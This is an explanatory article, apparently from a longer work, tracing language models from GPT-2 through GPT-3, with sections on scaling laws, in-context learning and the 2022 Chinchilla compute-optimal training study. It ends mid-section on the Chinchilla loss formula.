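# Frontier language model generations from GPT-2 to reasoning models and agents

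## What did GPT-2 show, and what made it possible?

Frontier language models are the most capable AI systems of their date that read and write text. Their history from 2019 to 2026 falls into five generations, each marked by a change in scale or training method that changed what the best systems could do. Version numbers follow these changes only loosely. OpenAI produced the first generation, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), through scaled pretraining, which applied one simple training task to more text and larger networks. For the second, developers trained such models further to follow requests, and ChatGPT (2022) made these instruction-tuned assistants famous. The third generation, GPT-4 (2023) and its rivals, was multimodal, taking images as well as text. The fourth consists of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025), which write out a long chain of intermediate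 steps before they answer. Developers train the fifth generation to act as agents, which work towards a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading the results.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, which describes the model as a direct scale-up of an earlier one, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. GPT-2's only training task was to predict the next word of web pages, but it also gained some ability to answer questions about a passage, translate and summarise. These abilities were mostly weak, but they improved with model size.

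### Predicting the next token

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which OpenAI built by byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts from the 256 possible values of a byte and repeatedly merges pairs of neighbouring tokens that often occur together, so a common word ends up as one token and a rare word as several. Since computers store all text as bytes, the model can assign a probability to any string, including misspellings and foreign scripts.

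Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, start from the standard way of writing the probability of a text $x$ with tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

The probability of the text "the cat sat" is the probability of "the", times the probability of "cat" given "the", times the probability of "sat" given "the cat". This formula is exact, so a model that predicts the next token well at every position also models whole texts well. It can also write by drawing a token from its predicted probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating.

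The predictions depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. They start out random. During training the computer runs text through the network, compares each prediction with the token that really came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the real token more probable. The quantity that falls in the process is the loss, the model's average error:

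$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Papers of this period often instead report perplexity, which is $e^L$ when $L$ uses the natural logarithm. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely continuations. Lower values are better for both measures.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. For a dense transformer (described below), which uses all its parameters for every token, this is about 6 × parameters × tokens. Of the six operations per parameter per token, about two compute the prediction and four compute the corrections. A model with 1.5 billion parameters needs about $9 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP for every billion tokens of training text.

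Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict tokens over a large body of text. This produces a base model, and all later training is called post-training. In 2018, post-training nearly always meant fine-tuning, in which a researcher trained the pretrained model further on labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked as favourable or unfavourable.

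### The transformer

Until 2017, the usual network for text was recurrent. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and after each one updates its hidden state, a summary of what it has read so far. The hidden state at position 500 depends on the one at position 499, so a computer has to process the text in order, however many processors it has. Information from the first token also has to last through hundreds of updates to influence the 500th.

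Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence. Their network, the transformer, relates tokens to one another by a calculation called attention. Every token begins as a vector, a list of numbers, to which the network adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors:

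- a query, which represents what information is relevant at this position,
- a key, which represents what this token offers to others, and
- a value, the content that other positions receive from it.

To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token. A large product means a good match. It divides these scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and passes them through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of all the values under those weights. With the queries, keys and values of a whole text stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the calculation is

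$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

In the sentence "the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the query of "it" may match the key of "trophy" if training has gone well. The vector for "it" then takes in information about the trophy. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ matters for training because it shrinks the scores. Dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax towards all-or-nothing weights, where the corrections to the parameters almost vanish.

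One such calculation yields only one set of weights per token, which is too few when a word has several relations to the rest of its sentence. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices, and combined the results. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately, and every layer repeats this structure. A model that predicts the next token must also prevent each position from receiving information from later positions, because those contain the answer. It does this by setting the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero.

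This masking allows parallel training. The full text is available during training, so the transformer can compute its predictions for all positions at once, each based only on the text before it. For a text of $n$ tokens, a recurrent layer needs a number of consecutive steps proportional to $n$, while an attention layer needs a fixed number. Transformers therefore make good use of graphics processors, which do many multiplications simultaneously. However, the work in an attention layer grows with the square of the text's length, because the layer compares every pair of tokens. The advantage of parallelism also applies only to training, since a transformer still generates text one token at a time.

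The first evidence came from translation. On a standard English-to-French test, a single transformer scored 41.8 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, after $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP of training. The best earlier system, which combined the outputs of several convolutional networks, had scored 41.29 with $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, about fifty times as much. That comparison is between one model and several, and researchers have since measured more carefully how much compute transformers save over recurrent networks.

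### From word vectors to BERT

Unlabelled text is abundant and labelled examples are expensive, so researchers had long tried to apply what a network learns from unlabelled text to tasks with few labelled examples. For most of the 2010s, they did this with word vectors. A program learned one vector for each word from a large corpus, and researchers used these vectors as the input layer of a network built for their task. The weights in all the other layers started as random numbers. The vector for "bank" was also the same in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans.

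Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) addressed the second problem in *Deep contextualized word representations*. Their system, ELMo, consists of two recurrent language models, one that predicts the next word and one that predicts the previous word. They trained it on about 30 million sentences and then froze it. ELMo gives each word in a new sentence a vector that depends on the whole sentence, computed as a weighted sum of the network's internal layers. Adding these vectors to existing systems set records on all six tasks they tried. On SQuAD, which tests whether a system can find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph, their baseline's score rose from 81.1 to 85.8. Researchers still had to design a separate network for each task and train it from scratch on top of ELMo.

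The alternative was to keep the whole pretrained network and fine-tune it. Earlier attempts had mostly failed because the models overfitted small datasets and lost what they had learned in pretraining. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, argued that the idea was sound but researchers did not know how to do the training. Their method, ULMFiT, pretrains a recurrent language model on 103 million words of Wikipedia, continues the same next-word training on text from the target task, and only then trains a classifier. During this last step, it starts updating the layers one at a time from the top down, and changes lower layers more slowly than higher ones. ULMFiT cut errors by 18 to 24% on most of the six classification datasets tested. With 100 labelled film reviews, it matched the accuracy of training from scratch on 1,000, or on 10,000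 if it could also train on 50,000 unlabelled reviews.

In June 2018 OpenAI combined this approach with the transformer. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer of 117 million parameters, later called GPT-1, on more than 7,000 unpublished books. To fine-tune it, they added a single output layer and rewrote each task as one sequence of tokens, such as a passage, a question and a candidate answer with separators between them. The model set new records on 9 of 12 datasets. Removing pretraining lowered its average score on a set of language tasks from 74.7 to 59.9, and replacing the transformer with a recurrent network lowered it to 69.1. The recurrent network had only one layer, so the second result is weaker evidence than the first of how well a strong alternative could have performed.

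A smaller experiment in the same paper anticipated GPT-2. Radford and colleagues suspected that a language model learns many tasks during pretraining because doing them helps it predict text. They tested this on the pretrained model before any fine-tuning. To judge whether a review was favourable, they appended the word "very" and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". Such methods worked steadily better as pretraining went on.

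Few people followed up that hint at the time, because four months later Google had a model that did better on the tasks everybody was measuring. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) objected in *BERT* that GPT-1 could use only the words to the left of each token. They instead picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained their transformer to recover the originals from the context on both sides. Also training it to judge whether one sentence really followed another gave a small additional gain. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, the larger BERT model scored 80.5 against GPT-1's 72.8. BERT set records on eleven tasks, and on SQuAD a combination of several BERT models scored 93.2, above the human figure of 91.2.

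There were good reasons in 2018 and 2019 to think that the field would continue this way. BERT had strong leaderboard results, and it also did well in a fair comparison. Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right model of the same size on the same data, and it scored 77.8 on SQuAD, against 87.9 for the gap-filling version without the sentence exercise. The method also took little computing time to use, since Google published the pretrained models and anyone could reproduce any result in the paper from them within an hour on one of Google's cloud processors. Larger versions did better even on a task with only 3,600 labelled examples, which suggested that still larger ones would improve further.

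But all of these results came after fine-tuning, so each task needed its own labelled data and a separate copy of the model. The comparison with left-to-right training also used fine-tuned models, with 110 million parameters. It did not test what a much larger left-to-right model could do without fine-tuning. A left-to-right model can also write text.

### What OpenAI built

GPT-2 kept GPT-1's design almost unchanged. OpenAI moved some normalisation steps, doubled the length of text the model can use to 1,024 tokens, and trained four sizes. The smallest is the same size as GPT-1, and the second smallest is the same size as the larger BERT. The name GPT-2 originally referred only to the largest, which has 1,542 million parameters.

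GPT-2 was trained on a new dataset called WebText. Earlier language models had mostly learned from a single kind of text, such as news or novels, and Radford and colleagues wanted as many kinds as possible. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, was large enough but contained many unintelligible pages. They instead relied on Reddit users to filter the web, collecting the page behind every outbound link that had earned at least 3 karma, the site's measure of approval. They then removed duplicates, as well as Wikipedia pages because many tests draw on them. This left slightly over 8 million documents, with 40 GB of text.

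The GPT-2 paper argues that a model can learn tasks such as translation by predicting text, because a single string can express a task, its input and the correct output. A translation exercise, for example, contains an instruction, an English sentence and its French equivalent. People also demonstrate tasks in their writing without being asked to. In WebText, a man complains about the word "perfume" and adds that the French "parfum" is somewhat better, and a news story quotes a Canadian politician in French and then gives the English. Forum posts end in summaries, and pages of frequently asked questions pair questions with answers. A model that predicted all of these texts perfectly would have to perform the tasks they contain.

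That argument applies in the limit, but it doesn't show how close a real model would get. Early experiments at OpenAI had suggested that learning this way is much slower than learning from labelled examples. Radford and colleagues used GPT-2 to test how well it works in practice. They call the setting "zero-shot", meaning that they changed no parameters for any task and used no task's training data.

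### The results

On the task closest to its training, predicting text from other collections, GPT-2 beat the best published results on 7 of 8 datasets, although the previous record holders had usually trained on text from the same collection. Some of the scores for the four sizes:

| Model | Layers | LAMBADA (perplexity) | LAMBADA (accuracy, %) | WikiText-103 (perplexity) | One Billion Word (perplexity) |
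|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best | – | 99.8 | 59.23 | 18.3 | 21.8 |
| 117M | 12 | 35.13 | 45.99 | 37.50 | 75.20 |
| 345M | 24 | 15.60 | 55.48 | 26.37 | 55.72 |
| 762M | 36 | 10.87 | 60.12 | 22.05 | 44.58 |
| 1,542M | 48 | 8.63 | 63.24 | 17.48 | 42.16 |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of passages where a human reader needs at least 50 tokens of context to guess it. GPT-2's record accuracy there came partly from a filter that the researchers added to rule out words unlikely to end a sentence; without it, GPT-2 scored 52.66%. The one failure was on the One Billion Word benchmark, where the sentences are shuffled, so a model can't benefit from long context.

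GPT-2's most striking result was in reading comprehension. CoQA is a set of conversations about a passage, with questions as short as "Why?". The researchers gave GPT-2 the passage, the conversation so far and "A:", and took its continuation as the answer. It scored 55 F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, which equalled or beat three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs. A fine-tuned system based on BERT was close to the human level of 89. GPT-2 often used simple shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage.

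GPT-2 did worse on other tasks. The researchers prompted it to summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for a summary, after the text. Its summaries averaged 21.40 on the usual measures of overlap with reference summaries, compared with 20.98 for three random sentences from the article and 31.55 for the first three. They sometimes got details wrong, such as the number of cars in a crash. Removing "TL;DR:" lowered the score by 6.4 points, so the plain-language hint steered the model towards the task. On factual questions with no passage to consult, GPT-2 answered 4.1% correctly, against 30 to 50% for systems that search documents. It scored 11.5 BLEU on translation from French, while the best system trained without paired texts scored 33.5. The researchers were surprised that it could translate at all, because they had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training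 data and only about 10 MB of French had slipped through. For both factual questions and translation, the prompt included a few worked examples, an early use of the few-shot prompting that GPT-3 would make famous.

Radford and colleagues concluded that GPT-2's zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able" in practice. The model's longer texts impressed the public more than its scores did. OpenAI said that it had hand-picked the published samples, that getting a good one took a few tries, and that the model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit. The model also described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

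There is good evidence that model size caused the improvement, but little evidence about the effect of the training data. The four models learned from the same text, so the differences between them come from scale, and scores on most tasks rose steadily with size. The largest model answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest. No matching experiment trained the same network on a narrower collection of text, so it is plausible but untested that WebText's variety also helped. Memorized test material explains little of the performance. On average, 3.2% of the eight-word sequences in the test sets also occurred in WebText, less than the 5.9% that these tests share with their own training sets, and removing every overlapping example from LAMBADA lowered accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%. The largest model's loss was still falling when training stopped, and it was about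 the same on text the model had seen as on text it had not. This suggested that a larger model with more training would do better, and within a year Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had fitted scaling laws to predict the improvement.

### The staged release

OpenAI at first published only the smallest model, saying that people might use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. It called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. Anima Anandkumar, director of machine-learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, replied that there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do such harm and called the policy the opposite of open. The online magazine The Gradient published an open letter requesting the full model and arguing that Photoshop forgeries had done limited damage because everyone knew about them. By contrast, Jeremy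 Howard, co-inventor of ULMFiT, warned that plausible text could flood the web and that nobody could filter it. OpenAI released the 345-million-parameter version in May 2019, reasoning that many others could already train something similar, and gave the two larger ones to selected partners who were studying the risks. It released the third size in August. That month, outsiders published their own copy of the full model, which they estimated had cost about $50,000 in computing. This weakened the case for continuing to withhold the original. OpenAI released the largest version on 5 November 2019 and reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far. The smaller versions had been public for months by then, so this finding was some evidence about their risks but very little about the largest model's.

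## What could GPT-3 do that GPT-2 could not?

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. Its design is almost the same as GPT-2's, but it has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. GPT-2 could attempt a task described in its prompt, but usually did it badly. GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in the prompt, and on some tests it matched or beat systems that researchers had fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples.

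### The bet on scale

GPT-2's scores had risen with size, but four models are few points from which to extrapolate. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied many more. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, provided that the other two were not holding it back:

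$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode tokens and positions. $D$ is the number of training tokens. $C$ is the training compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. The third law assumes that this compute is divided optimally between model size and data. The exponents matter more than the large constants, which depend on how the text is split into tokens. The exponents are small, so doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by only $2^{-0.076} \approx 0.95$, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. But the compute law held over eight orders of magnitude with no sign of levelling off. The network's shape made little difference. A wide network with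 six layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design.

Larger models also learned more from each token. Kaplan and colleagues therefore advised training a very large model and stopping well before its loss levelled off. In their fit, the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the amount of data only as $C^{0.27}$, so ten times the compute should buy about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens. (DeepMind researchers corrected this advice in 2022, in favour of more data.)

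The trend had to end eventually because data was growing so slowly that the compute law would at some point predict a lower loss than the data law allows. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two laws would cross at roughly $10^4$ petaflop/s-days and $10^{12}$ parameters, but warned that this could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. They also left open whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks.

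In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper on GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wanted to avoid fine-tuning, which needs a new labelled dataset for every task and can teach a model accidental patterns in that dataset. People usually need only a short instruction or a couple of examples to learn a new task. GPT-2 had shown that a model could work from a prompt alone, but its score on CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, was by then more than 35 points behind the best fine-tuned system. Brown and colleagues reasoned that if loss improved smoothly with scale, the ability to learn from a prompt might improve as strongly.

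### Training GPT-3

OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. For the largest, the usual rule for training compute gives

$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) = 3.15 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

Brown and colleagues report that training GPT-3 took $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ floating-point operations, a figure based on its exact parameter count of 174.6 billion. This is about 590 times the compute used for the larger BERT model. It equals 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is within a factor of ten of the point where the scaling laws contradict each other. OpenAI followed Kaplan's advice to train large models on comparatively little text. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with only 355 million parameters, had trained on more text, 2,000 billion tokens. Kaplan's formulas would have favoured an even larger model, with 300 billion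 parameters or more, trained on fewer tokens.

WebText, GPT-2's dataset, was far too small to train GPT-3. OpenAI returned to Common Crawl, the web archive it had rejected for GPT-2, and trained a classifier to pick out pages that resembled WebText and other trusted collections. Filtering cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The filtered text supplied 60% of the training mix, and an enlarged WebText, two collections of books and Wikipedia supplied the rest. OpenAI sampled trusted sources more heavily relative to their size, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but used less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

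As Kaplan had forecast, the loss kept following the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only a slight departure. The remaining question was how much the lower loss improved the model's abilities.

### Learning from the prompt

Brown and colleagues tested each model in three settings, none of which changes its parameters. A few-shot prompt looks like this:

```
Translate English to French:
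cheese => fromage
bread => pain
apple =>
```

The model continues the text, and the correct continuation is "pomme". A zero-shot prompt would contain only the instruction and the last line, and a one-shot prompt would add one worked example. In the few-shot setting, the researchers gave as many examples as fitted into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 can use at once, typically 10 to 100. They called this ability to pick up a task from the prompt "in-context learning".

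| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 one-shot | GPT-3 few-shot | Best other system in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (F1) | 55 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| TriviaQA (%) | – | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions (%) | 4.1 | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| LAMBADA (%) | 63.2 | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| QuAC (F1) | – | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE, high school (%) | – | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

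GPT-3 had to answer the factual questions in TriviaQA and Natural Questions from its parameters alone, yet on TriviaQA it beat a fine-tuned system that searched 21 million documents. On CoQA, GPT-3 achieved most of its gain over GPT-2 without any examples in the prompt.

The benefit of examples is clearer on LAMBADA, where the missing word always ends a sentence. OpenAI had needed a filter to enforce this rule for GPT-2. With fill-in-the-blank examples, GPT-3 could follow the rule without a filter, and its accuracy rose by ten points. The same examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points. On many tests, the gap between zero-, one- and few-shot results widened with model size, which Brown and colleagues took as a sign that larger models are better at learning in context. They illustrated this with an average over 42 benchmarks, but cautioned against treating that average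 as a rigorous measure.

Some abilities appeared only in the largest model. When given examples in the prompt, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without error and got 80% of three-digit sums right, but only about a quarter of four-digit sums. The 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit sums right only half the time. Memorization can't explain much of this, since a search of the training data found only 17 of 2,000 three-digit addition problems, and GPT-3's mistakes included failing to carry a one. GPT-3 also wrote short news articles, which readers could distinguish from human-written ones only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

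Some test questions remained in GPT-3's training data because a bug caused OpenAI's attempt to remove them to fail, and retraining the model was too expensive. Brown and colleagues rescored GPT-3 on only the questions that did not overlap with the training data. Most scores hardly changed, but the team flagged two tests where leakage might have helped.

### Where it failed

GPT-3's worst reading result was on QuAC, another set of conversations about a text, where it scored 13 points below an early baseline built on ELMo. On RACE, which comes from school English exams, it correctly answered about 47% of the high-school questions and 58% of the middle-school ones, while the best fine-tuned systems scored 90% or more. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one passage implies another, using items that people wrote to fool language models. GPT-3 scored between 34% and 40% on its three rounds,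 where guessing gives about 33%. It also did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

Several of these tasks require comparing two pieces of text. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 did poorly on them because it predicts text from left to right, and that a model of the same size that uses context on both sides, like BERT, would do better. They didn't test this. They also expected that scaling up text prediction would eventually reach its limits, and named three possible remedies: learning the training objective from people, reinforcement learning, and adding images.

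### How in-context learning may work

A model with fixed parameters can use examples only through the calculations it performs while processing the prompt. The best-understood of these involves induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied at the AI company Anthropic. A head is one of the parallel attention calculations in a transformer layer. Suppose the text so far is

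```
The cat sat on the mat. The cat
```

Two heads in different layers cooperate to predict "sat":

1. In an earlier layer, one head copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it. The vector for "sat" now records that "cat" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" looks for a position whose previous token was "cat". It finds "sat", and raises the probability that "sat" comes next.

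The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues propose that large models also have heads that apply the rule more loosely, by matching tokens with similar meanings. In the translation prompt above, such a head could match "apple" to the earlier English words and make a French word more likely after the arrow.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" examined 34 transformers during training. Induction heads formed abruptly, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Changes to the architecture that shifted when the heads formed also shifted when this improvement occurred. In small models, disabling the heads removed much of the ability, which is good causal evidence, but the evidence for large models was only correlational. The paper measured the ability by how much the loss falls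 between the 50th and the 500th token, which is broader than success on few-shot tasks.

Later work adds some causal evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on predicting artificial token sequences. When their induction heads were switched off, the two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest got much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads did little harm in any of the models. According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), these heads form later in training when contexts are longer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that the mechanism becomes more complicated in models with more layers and feed-forward networks. Nobody has traced all of few-shot learning in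 a model of GPT-3's size to induction heads.

A second account describes what the calculation achieves, whichever heads carry it out. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually keeps to one topic and format. Predicting its next token well therefore requires working out what kind of document it is. In a few-shot prompt, the hidden thing to work out is the task:

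$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{tasks}} p(\text{answer} \mid \text{task}, \text{prompt}) \; p(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

Each example in the prompt raises the probability of the tasks that fit it. On this view, the model learned to translate during pretraining, and the examples only indicate that the task is translation. Xie and colleagues proved that in-context learning can arise this way from artificial text with a simple hidden structure. Real text is messier, so the proof shows only that this is a possible explanation of GPT-3's behaviour.

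If the examples in a prompt mainly identify the task, their answers might not need to be correct. Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by replacing the examples' labels with random ones, so that a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell in the twelve models they tried, including GPT-3. The format, the kind of text and the set of possible labels mattered more than whether each label was correct.

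Random labels, however, give a model no consistent rule to learn. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) consistently reversed the labels instead. Small models mostly kept giving the ordinary answers, but the largest ones followed the reversed labels. So large models do use the labels when they form a pattern, even one that contradicts their training.

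GPT-3's results on word puzzles also suggest that the model did more than recognize familiar tasks. When asked to remove stray symbols inserted between the letters of a word, it succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. People rarely write such puzzles, so GPT-3 had probably seen few of them in training. Brown and colleagues thought that tasks range from those a model mostly recognizes, such as translation, to those it mostly learns from the examples, such as invented puzzles. The later experiments fit that view better than the idea that GPT-3 only recognized tasks or only learned new ones.

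### The dispute of May 2020

The first reactions to GPT-3 were unenthusiastic. In late May the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, argued that it was simply a bigger GPT-2, and that GPT-2 had already shown what larger transformers could do. He also found the evidence for learning from examples weak. On SuperGLUE, a collection of difficult language tests, the score rose with the first example and then stayed nearly flat. With 32 examples per task GPT-3 averaged 71.8, slightly above a fine-tuned BERT's 69.0 and far below the record of 89.0. He was also puzzled that the arithmetic prompts contained 50 solved problems. He thought a model that could add shouldn't need that many to identify the task as addition, and it was unclear what they would teach a model that couldn't add.

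Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, took the opposite view in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He had expected the returns to scale to weaken by about 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 was well past that size and they had not weakened. Its in-context learning had come from predicting varied text at sufficient scale, without anyone building it into the design. Because the design was old and training was cheap by the standards of governments and large companies, he argued that models with trillions of parameters were feasible and worth building.

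Branwen and nostalgebraist reached different verdicts on GPT-3, but both saw limits in testing it with standard benchmarks. Branwen thought these benchmarks largely missed what was new in the model. nostalgebraist complained that the paper focused mostly on them and too little on more interesting tests, such as using an invented word correctly after reading its definition. GPT-3 did this plausibly in every example shown, but there were only a handful.

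In June 2020 OpenAI opened an API that let approved users send GPT-3 prompts and receive its continuations without obtaining the parameters. People could now try their own tasks, and their samples changed many minds about what the model could do. Branwen recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that by the end of the year the paper had won a best-paper award and researchers were calling the result obvious. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarizes an October 2020 workshop whose participants found it remarkable that scale alone had produced such abilities. They also worried that nobody could list in advance everything a model that accepts any text might do, though the API let OpenAI restrict how people used it.

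In a later review of his post, nostalgebraist wrote that the API had "blindsided" him. He had assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting and that OpenAI reported it only to help people understand the model. He also withdrew his claim that the paper was just about the least interesting one possible, since it was worth finding out what happens at that scale. He stood by his criticism of the scores and of describing few-shot prompting as learning to learn. Min's results with random labels support the criticism of "learning to learn", although Wei's results with reversed labels weaken it for larger models.

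Branwen was right that further scaling would keep improving models, and the next generations depended on this. But his view of how models would scale needed revision. By May 2022, after DeepMind corrected Kaplan's advice, he expected the parameter counts of dense models to stop growing at Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion.

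## Why did parameter count stop being the measure of progress?

For two years after GPT-3, AI laboratories competed to train the largest language model. Parameter counts were easy to compare, and the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues gave laboratories a technical reason to spend most additional compute on size. In March 2022 DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, undermined that reasoning by training a model that outperformed its own largest one at a quarter of the size, using about the same compute. Mixture-of-experts designs, the cost of serving users and commercial secrecy later made parameter counts even less informative.

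### The race of 2021 and 2022

The table lists the best-known dense models of the period, with GPT-3 for comparison. The compute column estimates compute as 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175B | 300B | 1.7 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | Aug 2021 | 178B | 300B | 1.7 | $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ |
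| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, Nvidia | Oct 2021 | 530B | 270B | 0.5 | $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Dec 2021 | 280B | 300B | 1.1 | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ |
| PaLM | Google | Apr 2022 | 540B | about 770B | 1.4 | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |
| OPT | Meta | May 2022 | 175B | at least 180B | at least 1.0 | at least $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ |
| BLOOM | Collaboration led by Hugging Face | Jul 2022 | 176B | 350B | 2.0 | $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ |

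OPT and BLOOM were meant to give outside researchers a model of GPT-3's size, not to set a record. Their developers released the parameters, although Meta provided OPT's largest version only on request.

Megatron-Turing NLG was trained on fewer tokens than GPT-3, but fitting it into memory took a great deal of engineering. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) calculated that training takes 20 bytes of memory per parameter, or more than 10 terabytes for the whole model. Each graphics processor had 80 gigabytes of memory, so they spread each copy of the model over 280 of them.

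Gopher provides the clearest evidence of how much the extra size helped, because DeepMind also trained five smaller models on the same data for the same number of tokens. On the high-school questions in RACE, the English exam on which GPT-3 had done poorly, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 31% and Gopher scored 72%. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, also compares it with the best earlier language models on 124 tasks, and Gopher did better on 100 of them. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 academic subjects, it scored 60.0% against GPT-3's 43.9%. The gains were large and consistent in reading and general knowledge, but small in mathematics, logic and common sense, where Gopher did worse than earlier models on several tasks.

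Megatron-Turing NLG had nearly twice as many parameters as Gopher. It scored 0.2 to 2.9 points higher on three common-sense tests and 1.1 points lower on a fourth.

### Chinchilla

All the models in the table had trained on very little text for their size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how a developer with a fixed compute budget should divide it between parameters and tokens. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the answer in three ways:

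1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time. For every amount of compute, they noted which run had reached the lowest loss.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. A model that is too small can't make full use of the budget, and one that is too large sees too few tokens. The loss therefore forms a valley when plotted against size, and its lowest point marks the best size.
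3. They fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs.

The formula, with $N$ for parameters and $D$ for training tokens, is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

with $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens.

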